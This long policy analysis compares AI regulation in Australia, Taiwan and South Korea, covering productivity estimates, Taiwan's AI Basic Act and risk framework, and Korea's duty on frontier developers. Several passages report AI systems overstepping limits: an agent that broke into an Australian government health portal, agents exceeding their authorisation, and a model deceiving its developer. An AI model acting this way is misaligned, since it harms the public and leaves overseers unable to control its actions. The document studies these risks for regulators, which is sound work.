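The Commission began with studies of how AI might affect multifactor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. The studies estimated gains of 0.5% to 13% over ten years. After examining their assumptions, the Commission judged a gain above 2.3% likely.

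The Productivity Commission then converted 2.3% into a rise of about 4.3% in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. The second figure is larger because, in standard models of growth, businesses respond to higher productivity by investing in more equipment for each worker. The Commission then applied the 4.3% to current levels of population, employment and working hours. It described the result as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warned of considerable uncertainty. It was more confident in its media release, where it stated that AI "will likely add more than $116 billion".

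The Commission's figure of A$116 billion appears to be the increase in annual output once the full gain has arrived, not a ten-year total, although the Commission wrote that the extra output would come "over the next decade". A$116 billion is 4.3% of about A$2.7 trillion, which is roughly what Australia produces in one year. If the gain built up evenly, the extra output over ten years would total more than five times A$116 billion.

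The estimate also depends heavily on which study is right. Scaled in proportion, the lowest figure, 0.5%, would give about A$25 billion and the highest about A$650 billion. *Australia can adopt a third way on artificial intelligence* (2025), a critique from the University of Technology Sydney, notes that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu is much less optimistic than the Commission.

The Commission's A$116 billion is an estimate of what Australia might gain from AI. No step in the calculation involves regulation, so even a perfect forecast would not settle the argument about guardrails. To find what the guardrails would cost, an economist would have to estimate the loss from Australians using less AI under them, then subtract the value of any harm they prevented. If the guardrails cost Australia 1% of the gain, the annual loss would be about A$1.2 billion, and if they cost 10%, nearly A$12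 billion. The Commission's estimate gives no reason to prefer either percentage, or to rule out a gain from greater trust.

The government had used a very similar figure to support the opposite policy. Its 2024 proposals paper cited an estimate by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, that generative AI could contribute A$45 billion to A$115 billion. The department treated this as a reason to build public confidence through regulation.

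The Commission's better evidence about regulation was research on Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its final report cited findings that the GDPR had been costly to implement and had reduced economic activity and innovation, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into harnessing data and digital technologies*. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data. The research is therefore relevant to the ten guardrails, which would also have applied to many ordinary businesses, but it is weak evidence against a duty on a handful of frontier developers.

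### The National AI Plan

The government published its plan on 2 December 2025. The plan aimed to capture the economic opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. There would be no mandatory guardrails and no AI Act. Dogan Kosterit reports that the government had decided not to proceed with the guardrails "at this time", which left open the option of returning to them.

In the plan's safety chapter, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources defends relying on existing law as flexible and practical, and as a way to use regulators' existing expertise. The chapter does not mention the guardrails or explain why laws the department had called unfit for purpose in 2024 were now an adequate foundation.

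The economic motive is easier to document. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) describes the government's role as making sure that "settings are fit for purpose to attract and direct investment". Between 2023 and 2025, companies announced plans for Australian data centres that could exceed A$100 billion. In *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, the law firm MinterEllison infers that the light regulation was "seemingly designed to accelerate investment and innovation".

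That inference is reasonable, but the investment figures do not show that the guardrails were deterring investment. In 2024, the year its government proposed binding rules, Australia attracted A$10 billion of data centre investment, more than any country except the United States. Data centre owners may have cared more about land, electricity and a stable legal system, since more of the duties would have fallen on their customers, the AI companies.

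The Productivity Commission plausibly influenced the plan too. The plan closely follows its approach by having regulators look for gaps in their own areas and the government write targeted laws where necessary. The Commission's interim report came early enough to influence the plan, but its final report, which welcomed the decision, went to the treasurer on 10 December, eight days after the plan appeared. The loss of Husic, the Commission's advice, industry's objections, the hope of investment and that year's American trade threats all favoured shelving the guardrails. The public documents do not show which of them ministers found decisive.

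Voluntary guidance remained. The National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses use AI, had replaced the ten guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard with six "essential practices" in its Guidance for AI Adoption. The shorter list was easier for a small business to follow, but companies no longer had a binding version to prepare for.

### The AI Safety Institute

A week before the plan, the government announced that it would set up an Australian AI Safety Institute. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) describes it as the government's centre of technical expertise on AI safety. Ayres later confirmed a budget of A$29.9 million and an opening date of early 2026.

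The institute works on "upstream" risk, which comes from a model's abilities and how its developer builds it, and "downstream" harm, which people suffer when someone uses the system. It tests models, publishes research, works with similar institutes abroad and tells ministers when a law may need to change.

Ministers also said the institute would help ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law. It can do this by giving regulators technical advice, for example when they investigate a misleading chatbot. But the founding announcement gave it no power to demand a model or a company's test results, so, like Japan's institute, it depends on developers for access to unreleased models. It also cannot help enforce a duty to test for dangerous capabilities if no Australian law contains one.

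### How people responded

The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, called the plan an important step towards a "once-in-a-generation economic opportunity". Unions were less hostile than might have been expected, and Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions said the institute would play an important role in holding technology companies accountable.

Unions had mainly campaigned on other questions, such as whether employers would consult workers before introducing AI or use it to monitor them. The plan promised unions a part in those discussions. The media union, MEAA, was more critical of the economic reasoning behind the change. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) disputed the assumption that higher productivity automatically leads to higher wages.

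Legal scholars disagreed about the decision. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called it "a major reversal". Weatherall had served on the expert group that helped design the guardrails. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the decision to look for gaps before legislating, because AI has so many uses. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, an expert on evaluating AI, compared using existing laws for AI to regulating drones with road rules, and pointed out that AI agents now carry out tasks as well as generating text.

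The Greens, a smaller party to Labor's left, opposed the plan. Their senator David Shoebridge accused the government of offering "glib assurances" about existing law, according to Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*.

Public opinion complicated the government's argument in both years. Surveys gathered by the Productivity Commission show that Australians use AI about as much as people elsewhere but feel less positive about it. In a 21-country survey by Ipsos for Google, 49% of Australians had used AI in the past year, against an average of 48%. Stanford University's AI Index placed Australia among the countries least optimistic about AI. The department had argued in 2024 that distrust was slowing adoption, yet many Australians were evidently using AI despite their doubts. This weakens the claim that guardrails were necessary for economic growth,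 but not the case for them as protection. People who are uneasy about a product they use may want it regulated even more.

### Would existing law have reached a frontier developer?

Suppose an American company trained a model in Texas and discovered before release that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Suppose the company then added weak safeguards, told nobody and offered the model to Australians. The table shows what the main laws the government relied on could have done in this case.

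| Australian law | What it covers | Effect on the developer's training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | Personal information, including information in training data | Restricts some uses of data; requires no tests for dangerous abilities |
| Copyright Act | Copying of protected works | Concerns the material used in training, not what the model can do |
| Australian Consumer Law | Safety of products and honesty of sales claims | Could apply once the product is on sale; gives no right to see tests before release |
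| Online Safety Act | Illegal and restricted content, such as child abuse and terrorist material | Requires some generative AI services to assess risks, but only for that content |
| Therapeutic Goods Act | Medical products, including software | Requires evidence before sale, but only if the product is a medical device |

The developer's location is only part of the problem, because Australia can impose preventive duties on foreign technology companies. The search engine code under the Online Safety Act, for example, applies to services for users in Australia and requires search companies to keep AI features from returning child abuse material. Australia can also demand evidence of safety before a product goes on sale, as it does under its medicines law.

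No law on the list combined these powers and applied them to a general-purpose model's most dangerous abilities. An Australian regulator could have punished the company for lying about its product, and police could have prosecuted anyone who built the weapon. But nobody in Australia could have required the company to test for that ability, disclose the result or delay the release.

The government's claim was therefore much stronger for discrimination, fraud, unsafe consumer products and deepfakes than for frontier risk. The Commission's advice to improve existing rules was sound for the first four, where several reviews had found only small gaps. But the gap the department had identified in 2024 for frontier risk remained when the plan replaced the guardrails. In the plan, the government promised only that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

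## Taiwan passes a basic act without penalties, 2024 to 2026

Taiwan's legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, three weeks after Australia published its National AI Plan. President Lai Ching-te promulgated the Act on 14 January 2026 and it took effect immediately, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*. Almost all of the Act's 20 articles are instructions to the government. It contains no fines and does not require developers to test their models, report incidents or publish a safety framework.

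### The government's drafts

Legislators proposed AI laws before the government did. One group introduced a bill in May 2019, and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), a small opposition party, followed in September 2022, according to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* by the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin (2026). In March 2024, a week after the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act, members of the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, proposed a basic act. They wanted to ease fears that AI would replace workers, the Taipei Times (2024) reported.

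The National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that funds research, published the government's first draft on 15 July 2024 and gave the public 60 days to comment. K&L Gates' *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024) traces the draft's principles to foreign texts. The sustainability principle draws on the Hiroshima code, the human autonomy principle on an OECD recommendation, and the accountability principle on Singapore's framework for generative AI. The drafters also used an American "blueprint" for AI rights and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. None of these texts is legally binding. The EU had already adopted its binding AI Act, but the drafters took the transparency principle from the 2019 guidelines.

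One clause in the 2024 draft could have led to demanding rules because it required the government to make AI applications more trustworthy through standards, testing, labelling, disclosure and traceability, according to each application's risk. Research done before an application was in use would have had to follow the general principles but not the accountability rules.

The science council sent its draft to the cabinet in October 2024. In February 2025 the cabinet gave the bill to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), because that ministry already handled AI risk and data governance. Legislators grew impatient, and in June members of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) asked for the cabinet's version by 15 July. When two committees finished their first review on 4 August, they had agreed on only three provisions, according to the Taipei Times. The cabinet approved its bill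 on 28 August, a day before the legislative session ended.

The cabinet's bill had 17 articles and let the cabinet choose when the law would take effect, according to Lee and Li's *Draft of AI Basic Act Released*. K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025) calls the bill a slightly revised version of the 2024 draft. The cabinet added national security to the interests that the government must protect from harmful AI, and it decided against creating a new agency. It also narrowed the clause on trustworthy applications, which now required the government to settle liability and compensation for high-risk AI. The Act that passed keeps labelling and disclosure as a principle, and testing as a set of tools that MODA offers to other ministries.

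### What the legislature changed

The KMT and the TPP together held more seats than President Lai's DPP, so they could rewrite the bill. Chang describes several changes they made or tried to make.

Basic acts in Taiwan usually don't name a lead authority, and the cabinet's bill didn't either. KMT legislators insisted on one, and Article 2 gives the role to the science council. The legislators also wanted a national AI committee under the premier. The cabinet replied that existing meetings between ministries could do the job, but the legislature overruled it.

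Another KMT proposal became part of Article 11. Under that article, if rules on AI conflict with other rules, the government must give priority to promoting new technology and services, as long as it respects the seven principles. The science council's draft had contained a milder version. The KMT's Ko Ju-chun and his co-sponsors had also wanted to require the government to amend other laws if necessary, but the legislature left that sentence out. Chang doubts that Article 11 can do much, because under Taiwanese law a specific statute prevails over a general one.

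Two proposals that might have burdened developers failed. KMT legislators led by Wan Mei-ling wanted to make protecting intellectual property one of the Act's principles. Chang infers that others feared this would slow AI development. The TPP proposed that AI developers disclose relevant information and make their systems easier to explain and trace, within limits set by national security and commercial interests. This proposal came closer to a general duty of disclosure than any other Chang describes, though it was still far from one.

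The legislature also removed the cabinet's power to choose the act's start date. A separate resolution gave MODA and other ministries three months to assess how AI affects children, human rights and gender equality.

The opposition therefore expanded the law's provisions on organisation and promotion but left companies about as free as the cabinet had proposed. The cabinet's own bill had no penalties either, so the cabinet cannot blame a hostile legislature for their absence.

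### The 20 articles by function

Three articles cover the Act's purpose, the definition of AI and the start date. The table groups the rest, using the official text.

| Function | Articles | Who must act | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | 4 | Government | Follow seven principles when promoting AI |
| Organisation | 2, 6 | Science council, cabinet | Lead national policy; convene the AI committee at least once a year |
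| Promotion | 7–13 | Government | Provide education, budgets, subsidies, tax breaks, test environments and open data |
| Protection | 5, 14, 15 | Government | Prevent harmful uses; limit the use of personal data; help workers who lose jobs to AI |
| Risk rules | 16, 17 | MODA, sector ministries | Classify risks; write rules where needed; settle liability for high-risk uses |
| Review | 18, 19 | All government bodies | Update laws within two years; assess the risks of their own AI |

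Article 4 applies the seven principles to the government's promotion of AI. They are sustainability and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability. Chang concludes that the Act applies to the state, not to private companies or individuals.

Article 5 is the closest to an exception. If a ministry, after consulting MODA, decides that an AI product is a high-risk application, the product must carry a clear warning. The article does not specify who must attach the warning or what happens if nobody does. In practice, the responsible ministry would have to require the warning under another law.

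Article 16 requires ministries to restrict or prohibit AI uses that threaten life, liberty, property, national security or the environment, or that break laws on matters such as discrimination and false advertising. But they must do so "in accordance with law", which again means under other statutes. A ministry that already licenses hospitals or banks has existing powers it could use. If no existing law covers a developer, the ministry would have to ask the legislature for one.

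The government must decide who is liable when a high-risk application causes harm, and set up compensation or insurance. Article 17 exempts research and development before actual use from these rules, but they apply once a developer tests its system in a real environment or offers it as a product.

This exemption is a sensible protection for university laboratories, but it also covers the period when a frontier developer trains a model and first learns what it can do, which is when a safety framework matters most. The exemption is only from the liability rules, so a later law could still require tests before release. But the drafters evidently saw the period before deployment mainly as something to protect from regulation.

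### How the Risk Classification Framework works

Article 16 also required MODA to write a risk classification compatible with international ones. MODA issued version 1.0 of the AI Risk Classification Framework (人工智慧風險分類框架) on 7 July 2026. It covers only civilian AI. Government agencies must follow it when they write their own rules, but it does not bind developers or other private companies, as the lawyer Ken-Ying Tseng explains in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*.

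A ministry first lists the ways its industry uses AI or plans to, then compares each use with a table of 20 risks. Eight concern flaws in the system, such as security holes and biased results. Six concern how people use it, including fraud and cyberattacks. The other six concern society and the environment, and include "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to manipulate elections and public debate, which Taiwan has particular reason to fear from China.

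Next, the ministry classifies the use as high-risk if it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. At this stage, the ministry must ignore existing laws and safeguards, and it need not wait for anyone to suffer harm. Finally, it checks whether current measures are adequate and fills any gaps.

Suppose hospitals want to use an AI agent that reads patients' monitors and adjusts the pumps that deliver their medicine. The health ministry would describe the agent's purpose and technology, and list its developer, the hospitals, the nurses and the patients as the parties involved. It would then probably tick several of the 20 risks, including excessive trust in the system and an agent acting beyond its authorisation (B6).

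Even if the hospitals required a nurse to approve every change to a pump, the ministry would disregard that safeguard when rating the danger. It would very likely classify the use as high-risk, because an appendix to the Framework gives a medical agent that departs from its instructions and issues dangerous commands as an example of serious harm to life.

The ministry would then consider the nurse's approval, the rules on medical devices and its own guidance to hospitals. If it judged these only partly adequate, it could require a review before the agent is used, an outside audit, or records that let investigators reconstruct what the agent did. Because the use is high-risk, the ministry must also require a warning and work out who pays if a patient is injured. It would use the form to assess whether each new measure might hold back innovation, and under the Framework it should consider what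 patients would lose without the technology.

This is a reasonable procedure for a hospital. Ministries have a wide choice of responses, from praising companies that regulate themselves and favouring them in government purchasing to banning a use that current technology cannot make safe enough.

The procedure fits a general-purpose model less well, because a ministry starts from uses in the industry it supervises. A new model from California might have thousands of uses in dozens of industries, and the Framework does not name a ministry to assess the model itself. The Framework does recognise the dangers that safety frameworks address. Risk A4, "dangerous capabilities", includes deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without human direction, and one of its examples is a model that helps someone obtain information about controlled dangerous substances. But the Framework sets no computing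 threshold and does not ask developers to decide in advance which capabilities would stop a release.

### What ministries did in 2026

The cabinet set up the AI committee in March 2026, according to *From principles to practice* (Tseng, 2026), an article sponsored by Tseng's law firm, Lee and Li. Premier Cho Jung-tai chairs it. At its first meeting, on 23 June, the committee adopted in principle a national AI strategy prepared by the science council. Cho described the goal as "sovereign AI", meaning AI built on Taiwanese data and democratic values.

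The government has also begun to regulate its own use of AI. In May, Cho gave agencies until July to finish risk assessments and a year to issue internal control rules (Chung 2026, *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*).

Industry has mostly received guidance from ministries. The health ministry published guidelines on generative AI for medical institutions on 29 May. On 10 June the broadcasting regulator advised news organisations to disclose AI-generated content clearly, according to Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026). The financial regulator issued its guidelines in June 2024, before the Act. They impose no legal obligation, but Tseng expects them to work as a standard of care for banks because supervisors and auditors are likely to refer to them. The labour ministry was still working on guidance for employers in mid-2026.

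MODA published the three assessments the legislature had demanded. Experts ranked deepfakes among the top three risks in each, according to the Central News Agency's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高* (2026). In its human rights assessment (AI應用發展人權影響評估報告), MODA called the work a preliminary survey and left specific measures to other ministries.

Taiwan has no reporting system under the Act for incidents like OpenAI's Medicare breach in Australia in June 2026. Risk B6 in MODA's *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework* closely matches that behaviour, covering agents that obtain access to systems beyond their authorisation. B6 was probably not a reaction to the incident, because MODA had sent a draft of the Framework to the cabinet in March, according to the Framework itself.

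Article 6 requires the AI committee to hold a special meeting in a sudden emergency, but no article requires developers to tell the committee about an emergency. Taiwan can still learn of incidents from partners and from companies willing to share information. In September, the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, met American officials and large technology companies in Washington to discuss cooperation on AI and cybersecurity (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit*, 2026).

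### Why Taiwan chose promotion

The government linked the law to Taiwan's industry. The cabinet presented its bill as a way to turn the country into an "AI island", according to TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025). After the bill passed, MODA said the government would guide Taiwan beyond its advantage in semiconductors towards combining hardware with software (*Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*).

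Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and many of the servers that hold them, so it earns money when companies anywhere build more AI. In July 2026 the finance ministry expected that year's trade surplus with the United States to exceed $200 billion, the Central News Agency reported. This trade gives the government reason to want the AI boom to continue and to avoid annoying the American companies behind it, some of which buy Taiwanese hardware. The trade talks with Washington gave it another reason for caution.

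This explains the subsidies in the Act better than it explains the missing duties. A duty to publish frameworks would not regulate chip factories, and large developers already publish them under California's law, so a similar rule in Taiwan would hardly reduce world demand for chips. The reasons officials gave were about building an AI industry at home. They did not argue that binding rules would hurt exports, though they might have feared it.

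The wish to build that industry has shaped policy since. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eases investment rules for AI center infrastructure projects* that MODA began a programme in April to have private companies build and run AI computing centres. The government has a limited budget for these centres, so it offers investors tax incentives.

Taiwan also has few developers of large models. Its best-known public project is TAIDE, a language model for traditional Chinese that the science council supports. The Control Yuan, which investigates the government's conduct, found that the TAIDE team had to gather training text largely on its own. The team obtained only 58 public-sector datasets, and the government's open data platform carried two in full. Officials who read this finding would naturally worry more about having too little AI than about controlling it.

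Taiwan's shortage of local AI developers is a weak argument against a duty on frontier developers, because the duty would not apply to the local ones anyway. The shortage may still explain why such a duty attracted little interest.

The decision not to create a new agency helps explain how the Act distributes power. Each ministry keeps responsibility for its own field, MODA supplies a common method, and the science council coordinates. This saved money and avoided a dispute over who would lose authority, but it meant that no office had supervising developers as its main job, and the lead authority exists to promote research. The lack of a new agency made binding duties less likely but did not rule them out, since the cabinet could have given an existing ministry the power to collect safety frameworks.

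Taiwan's exclusion from most international bodies plausibly explains why its principles and risk categories resemble those of its partners. Following partners' standards lets Taiwan show that it belongs with them and helps its companies sell abroad. The 2024 draft borrowed openly from five foreign or international texts, Article 16 requires a risk classification compatible with international ones, and the Framework refers ministries to ISO standards. MODA also published the Framework on the second day of a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva.

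MODA may have timed the release to coincide with the meeting, but this is an inference. The borrowing is well documented, but it doesn't determine whether a law should have penalties, because Taiwan's partners had both kinds of rules. Chang classes the American, British, Japanese and Singaporean approaches as "soft law" and puts the EU and South Korea on the other side. Taiwan could have copied either group to match its partners. Choosing principles kept it compatible with both and avoided a dispute with the United States.

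### Does the Act postpone every hard choice?

The Act requires rules for high-risk AI but leaves ministries to decide which uses qualify, and it requires the government to settle liability without saying who should pay. Chang considers the lack of penalties a smaller flaw than the failure to spell out people's rights, and describes most of the text as policy statements with little effect. Commenting on the 2024 draft, the Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal advocacy group, argued that people are fully protected only when the law recognises their rights and enforcement works in practice.

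Defenders answer that a basic act is supposed to be general. PPC Land's *Taiwan drafts AI Basic Act amid chip dominance and regulatory gaps* compares the draft with Taiwan's other basic acts, which also set out only the government's broad responsibilities. On this view, critics are judging the Act before lawmaking is finished. Tseng calls it a framework law and advises companies to watch the rules that ministries write under it, which will determine what companies must do.

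The reply is a fair description of Taiwanese lawmaking, and Article 18 gives it some support. It requires ministries to amend laws that conflict with the Act and fill gaps by January 2028, a firmer commitment than Australia's promise to intervene if necessary. The Framework also gives ministries a common way to find the gaps.

It is much less certain that this process will produce duties for frontier developers. The Act sets no consequence for a ministry that misses the deadline, and a ministry can meet the deadline by concluding that its existing laws are good enough. Even a thorough review would go sector by sector, so the health ministry could finish its work on hospitals, and the financial regulator its work on banks, without having to ask what a developer found when it tested a model before release.

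## South Korea's binding law as a test of the explanations, 2024 to 2026

South Korea's AI law has the same kind of title as Taiwan's, but it places duties on companies, including a safety duty on developers of the largest models. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, during the crisis that followed the president's declaration of martial law. The Act merged 19 bills and had support from both main parties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

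South Korea is an American ally that depends on exports, and its government wants AI investment. Observers have used these conditions to explain why the other four governments avoided binding duties. If South Korea shared a condition and passed a binding law anyway, that condition alone cannot explain the other governments' choice.

### The duty on the largest models

The Act regulates generative AI, "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and hiring, and "high-performance" AI, the category meant for frontier models. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the safety duty on high-performance AI a world first. The claim is true only of individual countries, because California's law had taken effect three weeks earlier and the EU's obligations the previous August.

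Article 32 applies to AI that meets three conditions, according to BSA's (2026) submission to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The AI must have been trained using at least 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose a serious and far-reaching risk to people's lives, safety and basic rights.

The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister. The developer does not have to publish the results or decide in advance which capabilities would stop a release, so the Korean duty covers only part of what a framework duty requires.

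The Act leaves the details to a ministerial notice, which was still a draft in August 2026, seven months after the law took effect. Under the draft, a company would report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within another seven days, and explain the cause, the harm and its plan to prevent a recurrence within 15 days. California's usual deadline for a first report is 15 days.

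The draft also covers any company that brings a model within Article 32 through a "substantial modification". If a Korean company added 10^25 operations of training to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, it could take on the whole duty without knowing how the original developer had trained or tested the model. The original developer would have no duty. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, reasonably asks the ministry to limit the second company's duty to risks from its own changes.

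### Fines, foreign companies and the grace period

The ministry must issue a corrective order before it can fine a company for breaking the rules on high-impact AI, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The safety duty probably works the same way, since the Act has only one article on administrative fines. The maximum fine is about one-fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation, and equals 0.0002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

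A large foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative to deal with the government. According to Mondaq, the draft decree applies this requirement to companies that meet any one of three thresholds: total annual revenue of 1 trillion won, annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in South Korea over three months. Japanese officials have no such representative to contact when a developer serves Japan from California without a branch there.

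The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year. During that time it will defer investigations and fines except in cases of serious harm, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters on the US government's trade website. The duties are already law, but a company that neglects them is unlikely to be punished before 22 January 2027.

### Which models does it cover?

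No model is publicly known to have met all three conditions. The computing threshold alone excludes more models than its drafters probably expected. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

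Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, noted that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more. Even then, the ministry would have to find that the other two conditions applied.

Anthropic's figures support the Japanese study group's doubts about computing thresholds. They are also a problem for California and New York, which use the same threshold as Korea. The problem is smaller there because a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains a single model above the threshold. The Korean duty depends on whether the particular AI exceeds the threshold, so a developer could have no duty for a very capable model trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

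### Testing the explanations

The table compares South Korea with the other four governments at the time of each one's main decision.

| | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main decision | Act passed, December 2024 | Act passed, May 2025 | Act passed, December 2025 | Voluntary framework, January 2019 | Guardrails shelved, December 2025 |
| Leading frontier developer at home | No | No | No | No | No |
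| Government wanted AI investment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trump had threatened tariffs over digital rules | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety duty on the largest models in January 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

South Korea also had no domestic frontier developer. The government funds a national foundation model project, but in August 2026 Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chairman of the presidential AI council, called for a review of whether it could still narrow the gap with frontier models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The lack of a leading developer did not stop the National Assembly from legislating, and it probably made the duty easier to accept, because few Korean companies were likely to reach a threshold that the ministry had set with the American figure in mind. The same condition may explain why few people in Taiwan and Singapore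 demanded a duty, but it is a poor reason for rejecting one.

South Korea plainly shared the fear of losing investment. Seventeen articles of the Act promote the AI industry, from start-ups to data centres, according to the official English list published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has argued for developing AI responsibly rather than slowing down, the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in September. Companies also lobbied against the rules. In December 2025, a month before the law took effect, BSA (2025) urged the ministry to suspend obligations on businesses.

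The ministry let the obligations take effect but deferred most penalties. Amazon's cloud business later praised South Korea for emphasising guidance over punishment in the first year, but warned that differing national rules discourage AI investment, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. The wish for investment therefore seems to have softened the law without preventing it. Japan or Australia could have made a similar compromise, with a narrow duty and a delay before fines.

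American pressure is harder to test as an explanation. South Korea's National Assembly voted on 26 December 2024, almost a month before Trump took office, so its members did not have to defy his tariff threats to pass the law. But Japan's study group produced its draft report recommending voluntary measures on the same day. Both countries knew Trump had won the election and still chose differently, so expectations about him cannot have been decisive on their own.

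The Korean government brought the law into force in January 2026, after a year of American threats and a trade deal that included a promise about digital regulation. American companies had objected to parts of the law. CCIA (2025) listed its main concerns about the draft decree as transparency, the process for identifying high-impact AI, impact assessments and procedure. It did not include the safety duty on the largest models among them, although ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank, criticised computing thresholds as blunt.

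South Korea's experience suggests that American pressure is less effective against a law that already exists. Australia's ministers could shelve the guardrails without a vote, because parliament had never enacted them. Korean ministers would have needed the National Assembly to repeal or postpone a law that both main parties had supported. If the Korean vote had come a year later, the duty might have been shelved too, though there is no way to know.

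South Korea only partly shared the tradition of soft regulation. The government describes its approach as "minimum regulation", and regulators issue a corrective order before any fine, which gives companies a chance to cooperate. But the AI law's thresholds for requiring a local representative resemble those in the country's privacy law, so officials already had a statutory model for dealing with foreign technology companies. A preference for administrative guidance therefore remains a plausible part of the explanation for Japan. This explanation fits Singapore and Australia less well, because Singapore orders platforms to act against scams and Australia banned children from social media.

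The form of the law explains even less, because South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all passed basic acts and only South Korea's included a safety duty on developers. South Korea hosted a major AI agreement, the Seoul commitments, but that does not set it apart either, because Japan led the Hiroshima process.

### Could a middle-sized country rely on California and Brussels?

A better argument against a national duty is that it would add little. Officials in Seoul or Canberra can already read the frameworks that California requires large developers to publish. If a developer uses the same safeguards everywhere, people in Seoul also benefit from California and EU rules.

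A separate national law would bring new forms, deadlines and legal costs, and might lead developers to delay a model or keep it out of a market where they earn little. Britain has declined to write its own AI law partly because the law might only block its access to the most advanced models, according to 진 (2026), in *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯*.

The fear about access is reasonable, but a country that passes no AI law could still lose access to a frontier model through American export controls. Ha warned that these controls could return at any time, and cited the one Washington placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026.

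The argument also depends on foreign laws covering the right models and on foreign officials enforcing them. The EU's lower threshold should cover many models that the American state laws miss. But a government that relies on EU law has no say in whether the EU raises that threshold or delays enforcement.

The main counterargument is that California and the EU collect information for their own authorities. Their laws give Australia or Taiwan no right to an incident report. In the Medicare incident, for example, OpenAI told the Australian government in September 2026 that one of its agents had broken into a government website, and the government judged that the company had not disclosed enough, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026).

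Even California might not have been entitled to a report, because an agent that enters a health portal without hurting anyone may not meet its definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers deaths, injuries or property damage after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

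The Korean draft notice would cover more. It defines an incident partly by harm to "fundamental rights", which under South Korea's constitution include privacy. A company might therefore have to report a similar intrusion into Korean health records within 24 hours, if the model met the three conditions. BSA objects that the definition is so broad that companies could report minor errors, or assess fewer risks to avoid reporting them. The ministry could meet this objection by listing unauthorised access to public systems as a reportable event.

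A government also has no remedy under foreign rules. If a model harmed patients in Korean hospitals, only California's Attorney General could sue under California's statute, and he would not have to act for them. South Korea's law at least provides for an investigation, a local contact and a corrective order. Other governments could use their consumer or privacy laws, but those would rarely let them see what a developer had found in testing.

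A middle-sized country therefore has good reason to rely on other jurisdictions for published frameworks, but much less reason to rely on them for incident reports. It could skip a separate publication rule and still require developers to report incidents and answer questions. The Korean duty is close to this design, because the results go to the ministry.

### A small law that is still changing

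South Korea is only one case, and its duty was easy to accept. Few models are likely to meet all three conditions, and even a company that ignored an order would face only a trivial fine, so a government worried about investors could pass such a law with little risk of deterring them. The comparison therefore shows that these pressures do not rule out a binding duty, but it does not show whether a government under the same pressures could enforce a demanding one.

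Koreans disagreed about how much the law would do. In November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would hurt competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Both complaints were partly about the rules for high-impact AI, which affect far more companies than the frontier duty does. Six months after the law took effect, businesses were still unsure which systems counted as high-impact, the newspaper Edaily reported.

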